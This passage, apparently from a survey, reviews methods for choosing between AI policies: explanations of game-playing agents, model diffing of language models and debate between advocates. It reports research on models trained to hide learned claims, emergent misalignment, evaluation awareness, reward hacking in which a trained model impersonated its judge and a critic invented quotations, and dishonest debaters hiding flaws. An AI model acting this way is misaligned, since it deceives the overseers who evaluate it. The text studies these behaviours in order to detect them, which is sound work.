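Each group had only ten people, and 36% is barely better than guessing. More strikingly, people who saw the other clips scored far below chance. None of those clips showed the room used in the test, and the agent did well in the usual room. Frost and colleagues noticed that many participants assumed an agent that succeeds in one situation will succeed everywhere. In a second task, people predicted whether an agent would reach its goal, and the kind of clip made no significant difference.

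This experiment used a hand-written exploring policy that could reach every part of the building. In a larger world, developers would have to train the exploring policy, and it too would miss some places.

### Describing the whole policy

Contrasts are less useful when someone needs to know what a single policy will do. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, asked people to use a decision tree to predict an agent's next move in a maze. The complete tree gave an action for every situation. The contrastive tree gave an action only where the agent differed from "Alice", a simple policy that participants had memorised, and otherwise showed "same as Alice".

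People answered faster with the complete tree when both trees were large and when the complete tree was the smaller one. Even when the contrastive tree was about half the size, it had no significant advantage. Accuracy didn't differ significantly either. Having to recall Alice's rule may have cancelled out the benefit of a shorter tree. But the complete trees had at most ten end points, and one for a realistic policy could be far too large to read.

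This experiment doesn't contradict the Frogger results, because predicting one agent is a different task from choosing between two. But it suggests that a safety officer who has picked policy A from a set of contrasts should get a fuller account of A before drivers work alongside it.

*From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) presents SySLLM, a system that uses a language model to summarise an agent's behaviour. SySLLM turns each step of the behaviour into a caption, such as a note that the agent faces a locked door with a key to its left. The language model, GPT-4 Turbo in the paper's tests, reads captions from many episodes and writes several summaries. SySLLM then converts the summaries into numerical representations and keeps one at a moderate distance from their average, to avoid a summary that is too generic or too unusual.

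To check the summaries, Admoni and colleagues had graduate students watch videos of the agents and write their own summaries. With partial matches counted as half, SySLLM's summaries covered 84% of the students' points, and 84% of SySLLM's points were supported. Every expert rejected its claim that one agent frequently checked its path for walls.

In a study with 192 people, 75.5% preferred the text to a set of HIGHLIGHTS clips. But when participants had to match a summary to one of three short videos, those who read text did not do significantly better than those who watched clips. For one agent, readers were more confident but not significantly more accurate. One participant liked that the text explained why an agent seemed to turn at random. However, the language model was given only the agent's observations, actions and rewards, so any reason it gave was a guess. A developer choosing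 between agents should therefore check the text against clips.

SySLLM describes one agent at a time, so its summaries could have the same weakness as HIGHLIGHTS when two agents are similar. Admoni and colleagues leave comparative summaries to future work. Comparative summaries are easier to try on chatbots, because chatbots' behaviour is already text.

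## Describing in words how two language models differ

Model diffing is the search for systematic differences between two models. Language models produce text, so another language model can read two models' answers and describe how they differ. The simplest methods use only these answers, and turn thousands of them into a short list of statements of the form "model A does X more than model B".

Reading 1,000 pairs of answers at two minutes a pair would take 33 hours, while reading twenty statements about how the two models differ takes a few minutes. But a person who uses the statements to choose between the models needs them to be true and to cover the differences that matter.

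### From paired answers to statements

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, compared two methods of this kind. Both models answer the same 1,000 prompts, drawn from a collection of real chatbot conversations called WildChat. The first method then works as follows:

1. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads each prompt with its two answers and notes how they differ and which model shows each property more.
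2. The program replaces both models' names with a placeholder, so that "A is wordier" and "B is wordier" count as the same kind of difference. It converts each note into numbers that represent its meaning and groups similar notes into clusters.
3. Gemini summarises each cluster as one testable statement.
4. The program restores the names. The model that most of a cluster's notes name becomes the subject of the statement. If that majority is below 65%, the program discards the cluster.
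5. Gemini, now acting as a judge, checks each statement against the original answers and then against answers to 500 new prompts. It sees the two answers in random order and doesn't know which model the statement is about. It picks the answer that fits the statement better, or neither.

If 30 of 40 notes about caution describe model A as more cautious, the cluster stays, but if only 24 do, it is dropped. This filter removes noise, though it could also remove a real difference. For example, if A is more cautious about medicine and B is more cautious about law, the two differences cancel out when the notes on both fall in one cluster.

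The second method uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a language model's internal activity into many features, each active on only a few texts. A third model reads both sets of answers, and the method looks for features that are active much more often on one set. Gemini then describes those features in words. Kempf and colleagues also gave the reading model the prompts, because "Yes, you should do it" means something different after "Should I help my friend?" than after "Should I hurt my friend?"

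The two methods did about equally well, but the first produced statements that are easier to use. When comparing two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the first method found that the newer one organises information in tables. The second described the same difference as more frequent use of pipe and hyphen characters.

### Accuracy and frequency

Kempf and colleagues score each statement on the 500 new prompts in two ways:

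frequency = prompts where the judge picked either model / all prompts

accuracy = prompts where the judge picked the model named in the statement / prompts where it picked either model

An accuracy of 50% is no better than a coin toss. Earlier work had combined the two into a single score, equivalent to

frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1)

Very different statements can get the same score. A statement that applies to 10% of prompts and is always right scores 0.1, and so does one that applies to every prompt and is right 55% of the time.

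Kempf and colleagues tested the methods on models with a known quirk, which researchers had deliberately added by fine-tuning (further training on a small, specialised dataset). One was a version of Qwen-2.5-7B fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Such training tends to make a model give harmful answers on other subjects too, an effect called emergent misalignment. Both methods detected the bad advice. The last column below shows the combined formula applied to their results.

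| Statement about the fine-tuned model | Accuracy | Frequency | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives much shorter answers | 94.2% | 82.6% | 0.73 |
| Often makes up facts | 71.3% | 39.1% | 0.17 |
| Gives counter-intuitive or potentially harmful advice, often with too much confidence | 96.5% | 17.2% | 0.16 |
| Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 100% | 3.4% | 0.03 |

The combined score is more than twenty times as high for short answers as for dangerous advice, but hardly anyone choosing a model would weigh them that way. Frequency estimates how often the models differ in a given way, but the choice also depends on how much each difference matters. Neither frequency nor accuracy measures that, so the reader has to judge how bad the harmful advice is.

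Statements that apply more often tend to be less accurate. A narrow statement is easy for the judge to verify but seldom applies, and broadening it makes it apply more often but harder to attribute to one model. The statements in the last two rows describe much the same fault. The broader one, from the sparse autoencoder method, applied five times as often and was slightly less accurate.

A frequency of 3.4% also means just 17 of the 500 prompts, and 17 correct verdicts out of 17 are still compatible with a true accuracy of about 84%. The 3.4% is a share of all prompts, including the many that don't ask for advice, so it may be low because few prompts invited risky advice. If one prompt in twenty did, the model would have given risky advice in about two-thirds of those cases.

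Kempf and colleagues also had three language models rate how interesting each statement was, from 1 to 5. The plain statement about dangerous advice got 2.67, below the 3.33 for the statement about making up facts. A developer who used these ratings to choose what to read first would start with the wrong statement.

Differences between real releases are harder to describe. Statements about the fine-tuned models averaged over 87% accuracy with either method, but those about the two Gemini versions averaged 63% with the first method and 72% with the second. Kempf and colleagues did confirm the statement about tables by counting them directly. Tables appeared in 0.7% of the older version's answers and 13.9% of the newer one's, close to the 11.4% frequency from the judge's verdicts.

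### The quirk that neither method found

Another test model was a version of Google's Gemma trained to assume that the user is a woman without saying so. When asked what to wear to a wedding, for example, it gives advice for a female guest. Neither method detected this. Both reported instead that the model wrote shorter answers, repeated itself and sometimes made things up. These differences were real, but they were side effects of the training.

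Kempf and colleagues investigated why. Only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were well suited to revealing an assumption about gender. They drew 200 answers to each of those from both the original and the fine-tuned model. Fewer than 7% of either model's answers assumed a female user, and the two models did not differ significantly. A larger set of 513 suitable prompts gave the same result. The judge was also unreliable. It counted the phrase "especially for women" as an assumption about the user in one travel article but not in another.

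The behaviour hardly appeared in the answers, so even careful clustering could not have found it. A developer can add prompts about clothes or health, but only if they already suspect a problem with gender.

An AI agent that writes its own prompts might avoid this problem. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* (2026) describes one that can question both models for up to ten rounds and follow up on odd answers. It is instructed to assume that the models are identical until it has strong evidence that they differ, and it raised few false alarms when they were identical. When it compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3 Pro, it found a difference that a person choosing between them might well want to know about. The older model often adds suicide helplines when it refuses a request about weapons, even if nobody has mentioned self-harm.

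The agent also missed the Gemma model's assumption about gender, though it could have asked about weddings. Google DeepMind attributes this to the test model, whose training had caused more obvious differences, such as short and poorly formatted answers. That may excuse the agent, but a real release candidate could also have a subtle fault alongside several obvious changes.

In a separate test, the researchers gave models artificial habits that appeared only under certain conditions. The agent was better at identifying the habits than the conditions that triggered them. For example, it detected that one model indented code differently, but not that this happened only when the prompt mentioned an animal. An agent that was shown only the altered model missed the indentation and reported that the dogs and cats in the model's stories were all named Barnaby. The altered model was the original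 with some answers rewritten, so the original presumably had this naming habit too, and comparing the two would not have revealed it.

### Predicting behaviour from a description

A true statement may still be too vague for a reader to predict what a model will do. In *VERBA*, Doda, Javaji and Zhu (2025) measure how well a reader can predict a model's answers from a description. They compare pairs of small classifiers that are about equally accurate but often disagree, such as two decision trees trained on records of blood donors. One language model sees a sample of inputs with both classifiers' answers and describes how the two differ. A second language model gets the description, some new inputs and the first classifier's answers to them, and predicts the second classifier's answers. The classifiers then swap roles.

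Match accuracy is the share of correct predictions on inputs where the classifiers agree, and mismatch accuracy is the share on inputs where they disagree. A reader who ignored the description and copied the first classifier would get 100% on matches and 0% on mismatches. On a yes-or-no question, a reader who copied it but reversed a random 30% of the answers would get about 70% and 30%. The two figures would add up to about 100% whatever share of the answers were reversed at random. With the best descriptions of the blood-donor trees, the reader scored 83% on matches and 70% on mismatches, which add up to well over 100%, so the descriptions clearly gave it some information about where the trees differ.

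The headline result, an overall accuracy of up to 80%, is much less impressive because the trees disagreed on 20–25% of inputs. Copying the first tree's answers would have scored 75–80%.

The descriptions improved when the language model that wrote them could also see the trees' rules. With GPT-4o as the writer, the reader then scored 92% on matches and 73% on mismatches. Seeing the weights of small neural networks helped much less, and a chatbot has billions of weights.

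*BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) compares the probabilities that two language models assign to each word in existing text. It groups words that occur in similar contexts and that one model predicts better than the other, and a language model labels each group. A label might be "old-fashioned spelling" or "exclamation marks after emotional statements". The paper also checks these descriptions against text that the models generate on their own.

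Tjuatja and Neubig picked eight labels that referred to specific strings, such as tabs, commas and quotation marks. Each label implied that either Llama 2 or OLMo 2 would use the string more. They had both models write 500 passages with no prompt, and six of the eight predictions were correct. One of the other two concerned "morrow", as in "to-morrow", which didn't appear in any passage. In a sample of 5,000, Llama produced it 20 times and OLMo never did.

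These two models predicted text almost equally well overall, yet among the pairs Tjuatja and Neubig compared, those from different families, like this one, showed the most distinct differences. A single score can therefore hide a lot of variation. But much of the variation here was in punctuation and spacing, which would rarely determine which model to use.

### Looking for differences inside the models

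A change in training can leave traces even where the answers look normal. Diff Mining, a method from Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, looks for these traces in logits. A logit is the score that a model gives to each possible next token before it turns the scores into probabilities. For each token v, the method calculates

change(v) = logit(v) in the fine-tuned model − logit(v) in the original model

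One method compares the two models' logits at the first 30 positions of about 1,000 ordinary web pages. At each position, it lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most from one model to the other, then counts how often each token made the list. A model fine-tuned on documents about baking may slightly favour "cake" even on a page about taxes. The increase is far too small for the model to write the word there, but the count makes it noticeable if "cake" rises on many pages.

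Kocher and colleagues tried this on a model that had learned 52 false claims about what reward models prefer and had then been trained to hide them. The claims included that reward models favour recipes with chocolate, even where it doesn't belong, and that they penalise a feature of the programming language Kotlin. "AI", "Kotlin" and "chocolate" all came near the top of the list. The tokens pointed to at least a third of the 52 claims without anyone asking the model a question. Which tokens appeared still depended on the choice of text. Multilingual text brought up words for colours, which matched a claim about answers in Spanish.

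Diff Mining needs two models that divide text into the same tokens, which usually means two versions of one model. A crosscoder can compare models with different designs by using their activations, which are the numbers each model computes internally as it processes text. It learns a single dictionary of features for both models and reconstructs each model's activations from the few features active at that moment. Ordinary training favours shared features, because each one reduces the reconstruction error for both models. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, therefore reserve part of the dictionary for each model, so that a feature reserved for one can't contribute to reconstructing the other's activations.

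A language model then describes each reserved feature from the texts that activate it most. To check that a feature affects behaviour, the researchers turn it up or down while the model writes, which is called steering. In Qwen3-8B they found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. The model normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Turning the feature up made it write propaganda, and turning it down made it answer more truthfully. Llama 3.1 8B had a feature for American exceptionalism. The researchers were looking for political features, but they hadn't expected to find a feature in GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals on copyright grounds. Turning it up made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

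A person could have noticed the normal refusals by asking the right questions, but the crosscoder pointed to the subject without anyone having to think of it.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the original model's activations from a fine-tuned model's and feeds the result to a network trained to describe activations in words. The paper tests this method on models trained to play a guessing game about a secret word without ever saying it. For most of these models, the description included the secret word. The most useful activations came from before the user's prompt, so the method worked without the model writing anything. The method did less well at detecting emergent misalignment, where it beat a baseline that used only the models' answers but not the best methods for comparing models.

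### False alarms

The method is so sensitive that it also picks up irrelevant tokens. About a third of the top fifty tokens for the model with 52 false claims were digits, placeholder letters or common words such as "for" and "and". When Kocher and colleagues mixed general web text into the training of other models, vulgar and pornographic terms often rose in the ranking too. Even a relevant token identifies only a subject. An auditor who sees "Kotlin" knows where to look, but not what the model has learned about Kotlin or whether it matters.

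Most of the features that Jiralerspong and Bricken found in only one model did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. In an artificial test with known answers, reserving features for each model found more of the real differences but usually raised more false alarms. They consider this a good trade for safety work, since a person can check and dismiss a false alarm but can't check a difference the method never reported. That is reasonable if someone has time to check, but a person given the unchecked list would struggle to choose a model from it.

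The results also vary from run to run. Across five runs with different random seeds and settings, the Communist Party feature appeared every time, the American exceptionalism feature four times, and narrower features about subjects such as Taiwan two or three times. A developer who trained only one crosscoder could easily miss a feature that would appear in a second.

Crosscoders can also work poorly when comparing a model with its fine-tuned version. *What we learned trying to diff base and chat models* describes artifacts in this setting and a simpler alternative, training a sparse autoencoder directly on the difference between the two models' activations. This method found many more features specific to the chat model than the crosscoder did.

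### Use before release

Developers have started to compare models in these ways before releasing them. As Jiralerspong and Bricken note, Anthropic used model diffing on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to track how evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, emerged during training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for that model also has a section on amplifying differences in logits. Goodfire's *Model diff amplification* gives the formula for this technique:

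amplified logit = logit after training + α × (logit after − logit before)

Suppose training raised the logit of a dangerous first word by 2 and left the alternatives unchanged. With α at 2, amplification multiplies the word's odds by e⁴, or about 55, so odds of 1 to 10,000 become roughly 1 to 180. Rare behaviour then appears in a sample small enough to read. If α is too high, the model's text stops making sense.

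Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a section on "white-box model diffing", which means comparing models with access to their internals. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) describes a method that works from answers instead, replaying past conversations with a candidate model to preview how it would behave in use. The prompts are realistic, but a fault that appears in one conversation in a million would still be easy to miss.

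Anthropic compared one model at different stages of its training, and OpenAI's replay previews a single candidate. In neither case does a person read descriptions of several candidates and choose which to release. Google DeepMind suggests comparing release candidates as a future use for its agent.

No published study appears to have tested whether people choose better language models after reading descriptions of how the models differ. In VERBA, a language model read the descriptions, and Tjuatja and Neubig judged most of their results by inspecting them. Kocher and colleagues came closest to measuring practical value. They found that an AI agent given the list of tokens from Diff Mining identified what a model had been fine-tuned on better than an agent without the list, but this is a different task from deciding whether to use the model.

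In the studies of video clips and summaries of game-playing agents, people were often at least as confident in a wrong choice as in a right one, which is a reason for caution. A fair test for language models would give one group written descriptions of the differences and another group raw pairs of answers, with the same amount of time for each. It would also need candidates with a serious but infrequent fault, like the harmful advice that appeared in 3.4% of cases, to see whether readers give it enough weight.

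## Debate between advocates of rival candidates

In a debate, each candidate has an advocate, usually another AI system, that wins only if the person picks its side. This gives the advocates an incentive to look for rare but dangerous differences between the candidates. A language model that only describes how the candidates differ has no particular incentive to do this, because it gains nothing from the person's choice.

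*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions that people can't judge unaided. Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge then picks as the winner the one that made the most useful true statement. The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as a hypothesis to test.

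### Narrowing a dispute to one step

One example is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims there are 1,230 primes below 10,000, when there are really 1,229. The judge can't count them all, but can ask Alice for the totals in each half of the range. She gives 669 for the lower half, which is right, and 561 for the upper half, which is one too many. Her opponent, Bob, points to the upper half, and Alice has to split that total in the same way. After at most 14 splits they are arguing about a single number, perhaps 9,991. The judge finds that 9,991 is 97 × 103, so it isn't prime and Alice loses.

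The judge only added up some totals and checked one number. Bob did the hard part, which was identifying the wrong total at every split.

Irving and colleagues use complexity theory to show how far this can go. They replace the judge with a computer program, H, that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, H can answer the questions in a class called P. If Alice may give H a proof to check, it can also handle NP, the class of questions whose "yes" answers have quickly checkable proofs. If Bob may then object, Alice wins when

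there is a statement x such that, for every reply y, H(question, x, y) = 1

Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the question's length, debate can answer every question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes playing Go perfectly when the number of turns is limited.

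*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that debates can settle essentially the same class of problems even if the judge reads only O(log n) bits of the transcript, where n is the length of the input, so doubling the input adds only a fixed amount of reading.

These results assume that both debaters play perfectly and that the judge applies the right procedure without error. The PSPACE result also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and don't expect practical systems to solve everything in PSPACE. The result shows that a weak judge doesn't necessarily limit what a debate can settle, but it doesn't show that a person with prior opinions would pick the right winner.

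### An advocate for each candidate

Debate becomes a form of policy-level choice if each advocate defends one candidate policy. Irving and colleagues allow for answers too long to show the judge, such as a 100-page report, by letting the debaters reveal small parts of them. A policy is an extremely long answer of this kind. An advocate can reveal part of a policy by running it on one input, and will naturally pick the input on which the rival policy does worst.

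A software company might compare two coding agents on 10,000 test tasks before choosing one. The agents write different code almost every time, but only one difference is harmful. When moving a customer database, agent B deletes the backup before checking that the copy worked. A reviewer who checks 300 tasks at random has a 3% chance of finding this. Those checks would take 60 hours at twelve minutes each, the rate in Peng and colleagues' study of agent records. A 95% chance would require 9,500 tasks and 1,900 hours. But if A's advocate knows about the deleted backup, it can name the task, and the reviewer only has to read the relevant lines of the log. An automatic search for disagreements would be less useful here than it was for driving clips, because it would flag nearly every task.

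A debate is unlikely to reveal a fault that both candidates share, because neither advocate gains by raising it. If both agents delete the backup, for example, A's advocate could accuse B, but B's advocate would reply that A does the same, and the reviewer would be no closer to a choice.

Advocates also can't report a fault they haven't found. One that has tried only 300 random tasks has the same 3% chance of finding it as the reviewer. Advocates can usually search more widely, because computing time is cheaper than a reviewer's time, but the company still has to pay for the search, which may find nothing.

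Even a true example can mislead if the reviewer doesn't know how common the problem is. B's deleted backup is dramatic, but A might leave a security hole in one task out of fifty. The prime-counting method could settle a dispute about frequency. A's advocate claims that a certain number of the 10,000 tasks have security holes, B's advocate disputes the number, and they keep splitting the list until they have narrowed the disagreement to one task. This works only if the reviewer can recognise a security hole in that task.

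Debate is harder when the agents being compared behave partly at random, because an advocate can present a run that almost never happens. Irving and colleagues found a similar problem, which they left unsolved, in debates about simulations that involve chance. A dishonest debater can choose the random events so that every step looks plausible but the final outcome is very improbable.

One experiment suggests that evidence picked by opponents can be better than a random sample. The judge was a neural network trained to recognise handwritten digits from six random pixels, and it was right 59.4% of the time. Two debaters who could see the whole picture then argued for different digits, revealing three pixels each. The honest debater won on 74.4% of the pictures, and on 88.9% if the dishonest debater had to name a digit before the first pixel was revealed.

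The rules about evidence also affected which lies worked. Debaters could reveal only lit pixels, so an honest debater couldn't point to a dark spot where an 8 would have a stroke. This is probably why the liar could easily pass off a 5 as an 8. A debate between policies could have the same problem if advocates are allowed to submit only examples of bad behaviour, because an advocate would struggle to show that its candidate avoids a particular mistake.

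### Experiments on debates about answers

Early tests with people were discouraging. Quanta Magazine describes a 2022 study in which people read AI-written arguments for different answers to hard multiple-choice questions and did no better than people who didn't read the arguments.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had more success by giving the debaters information the judge lacked. Two AI systems read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it, while the judge saw only their arguments. People judging these debates were right 88% of the time and AI judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% when they had neither the story nor the arguments. The study also compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer and the judge asks questions.

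Debate helps less when the judge can already see everything. In 2024, Kenton and others at Google DeepMind tested it on such tasks in mathematics, coding and logic. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes that study's gains over consultancy as smaller than those in the hidden-story experiments. A reviewer choosing a policy faces both situations. The reviewer hasn't seen most of the 10,000 tasks, so an advocate can supply missing facts, but once the log is on the screen, the reviewer still has to understand it.

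Elasky and colleagues investigated when a critic helps a judge evaluate an answer that the judge can see. One AI model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The researchers measured the judge by macro-F1, which averages its performance on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

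| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) |

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better at this, and the judge tended to summarise the claims without checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a company could check for both conditions before relying on advocates. The critic's first statement provided nearly all the benefit and later rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a useful debate may be short.

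Weak judges may do better if the two sides cooperate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), AI consultants worked through their disagreements step by step instead of trying to win. This method beat debate by 6.3% on average with the weakest judge but did worse than debate with two stronger judges.

The most relevant recent test is *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). People chose between two statements about little-known scientific and technical subjects, then chose again after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Each copy argued for three turns of up to 100 words. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is a real improvement but still poor for a choice between two options. Consultancy produced no gain. Groups that combined their judgments by weighted voting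 reached 65.3%.

Results for AI judges were mixed in the same study. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall was not quite statistically significant.

Someone choosing a policy also has to generalise from the cases in the debate to cases nobody discussed. Carro and colleagues tested something similar by asking some people about a related statement after the debate. They say the benefit transferred, but the rise from 50.6% to 58.4% was not statistically significant.

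Engels and colleagues compared four oversight games in 2025, according to Elasky and colleagues. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the AI system, but success rates in all four games fell as the overseen system became stronger.

### Debaters trained to win

The debaters in those experiments were finished models. Training them to win could make them better at finding faults or at fooling the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on mathematics problems, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged whether each answer was right. Without a critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell as the model learned tricks such as adding comments that impersonated the judge. With a critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed there. Training on the true answers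 reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between that result and the peak without a critic.

In another setup, the judge saw two solutions side by side with no critic. The model learned to fool the judge even faster than when the judge saw a single solution, so having alternatives to compare did not by itself protect the judge.

The critic also learned tricks. Without a word limit, it wrote long critiques and won almost every time. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, the critic often invented quotations. An advocate for a coding agent would find it harder to invent evidence, since the reviewer can rerun the task, but it could still exaggerate the importance of a genuine example.

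### Debate over whole policies

No published experiment appears to have used debate to choose between whole policies. The evidence comes from debates about single answers and may not apply to a judgement about 10,000 tasks at once.

The nearest case is Sukovic and Radanovic (2024), in *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making*, which has AI agents argue about treatment for patients with sepsis. A baseline policy recommends one treatment, and a policy in training recommends another. Two agents take turns revealing facts about the patient from a list of 44, each supporting one treatment. A model of a human judge sees only those facts and decides which treatment they justify better. Its verdict becomes part of the reward for the policy in training:

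reward = (1 − λ) × medical outcome + λ × debate result

The judge model strongly preferred the treatments chosen by the resulting policies to those chosen by the baseline, and the policies' medical results were almost as good as the baseline's. But each debate was about one patient at one moment. The verdicts were used to train a policy case by case, as in output labelling, and not to choose between the two policies as a whole.

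Researchers have also ranked language models by having them debate each other. In *Auto-Arena* (2024), a committee of AI judges scores the contestants, and *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models via Debates* (2024) reports rankings that generally match those from human votes on Chatbot Arena. These contests reward debating skill, and a coding agent that wins every debate could still do damage, such as deleting a backup. Irving and colleagues point out that an amateur can guess which of two professional Go players is better by watching one game, but that works because the amateur wants to measure skill at winning Go.

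### A flaw that neither side can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported a serious problem in debates between people about physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument containing a fatal error that neither side could find. This is known as the obfuscated arguments problem.

One example uses RSA-2048, a very large product of two primes. A quick test shows that it has prime factors without revealing what they are. The dishonest debater claims that it has none, and splits this into the claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which without factoring RSA-2048.

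A debate about coding agents could go the same way. Suppose B's advocate has good reason to think, from how the company trained A, that A does something harmful in one of the 10,000 tasks, but doesn't know which. A's advocate claims that A does no harm in any of them and splits the list in half. B's advocate has to guess which half contains the harmful task at every split, and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending at the right one. The reviewer will almost certainly see a harmless task and side with A's advocate.

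The reviewer can't simply distrust long arguments, because the debate would look nearly the same if A really were harmless. In both cases, one advocate insists that the argument has a fault somewhere, and every step the reviewer checks is fine. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can be trusted only for arguments small enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough to fail only if they contain many flaws. The PSPACE result avoids the problem by assuming the debaters have unlimited computing power, which would let them factor RSA-2048.

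In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) respond by changing Bob's job. Alice, the prover, still divides her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, now gives each one a probability of being true instead of having to say which is false. Alice then picks a claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this until the judge can check a claim directly. If Alice got the direction right, her reward is larger the further off Bob was.

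Bob can say that each half of the task list has a 50% chance of containing the fault. If Alice doesn't know where the fault is either, she can't reliably show that he is wrong. She also earns an initial reward for agreeing with Bob's estimate of the main claim, so a false claim that Bob thinks unlikely earns her little. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can avoid losing to Alice on average, using about as much computation as she does, as long as each claim divides into only a few parts.

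An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if her argument is stable. Suppose each smaller claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong. The argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion then has a probability of at most ρ × ε of being wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. If a tenth of the favourable studies were overturned, a majority of studies would still favour the drug, and ρ is only 4, however many studies there are.

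The claim "Agent A did better than agent B on most tasks" can be stable in the same way. "Agent A did nothing harmful on any task" is much more fragile because one exception makes it false. If a claim depends on q smaller claims that must all be true, ρ equals q, but the method saves substantial work only when ρ is much smaller than q. The method is therefore better suited to comparing typical performance than to proving that an agent never deletes a backup. When no stable argument is available, the method rejects Alice's claim even if it is true. That is safer than accepting a false claim, but it could lead a company to reject a harmless agent.

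The first version of the paper defined stability in a way that caused an error in its main theorem. Three of the paper's current authors found and fixed the error. Barnes commented on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a post about the method. She praised the technical work but did not think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem.

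### Who picks the evidence

Debate and a fixed disagreement summary both show a person a few examples out of thousands. They leave out different things.

| Who picks the examples | Incentive to leave something out | What the person is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed program | None | Cases that its ranking rule undervalues |
| One advocate | Hides its own candidate's faults | Evidence for the other candidate |
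| Two opposing advocates | Each hides its own candidate's faults but exposes the other's | Faults that both candidates share or that neither advocate knows about |

With the bus policies, the DISAGREEMENTS ranking would have left out the pedestrian clip. An advocate for policy A would probably show that clip first, since it is the most likely to persuade the safety officer. But a program makes the same kind of omission every time, so a developer can study its rule and correct it. Advocates' omissions are harder to predict because advocates adapt to the judge.

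Relying on a single advocate is risky. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that when people questioned a lone human expert in an earlier experiment, they made many of their mistakes because the expert obscured relevant evidence. AI judges can also trust a lone advocate too much. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), an untrained GPT-4-Turbo judge agreed with the advocate 72% of the time, although the advocate was right only half the time.

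Adding an opponent helps only if the opponent is good enough. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) compares debate to court cases, where the more skilful lawyer may win and either side can surprise the other with evidence it withheld. Irving and colleagues recommend using the same model for both debaters so that neither is stronger. This is a good reason not to let the candidates argue for themselves. The advocates could also exchange their examples in advance, so that each has time to rerun the tasks and prepare a reply.

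Even when the advocates are equally skilled, the number of examples each presents may not show which side has more. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) considers a judge who hears four true examples from each side. If one side had 32 to choose from and the other had 8, both can easily find four, so the judge sees a tie. The paper proposes that the judge instead announce a random ranking of every possible set of four examples, and that the side submitting the higher-ranked set win. The side with 32 examples can make 35,960 different sets and the side with 8 can make only 70, so the side with 8 has a 0.2% chance of winning.

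With this rule, a reviewer could check only eight examples and find out which coding agent has more known faults. But the rule counts every fault equally, so an agent that once deleted a customer's backup would usually beat one that left 32 misleading comments in its code.

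## Choosing which chatbot version to release by user preference

Unlike a reviewer reading a debate, chatbot users often don't know that there are two candidates or that a choice is being made. In a user trial, or A/B test, a company gives each candidate to a random group of users and compares how the groups respond. Users judge the candidates while using the chatbot for their own purposes, so the company gets a lot of human judgement at little expense. In April 2025, OpenAI used such a trial to choose a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, but withdrew the new version within days.

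### How HH won

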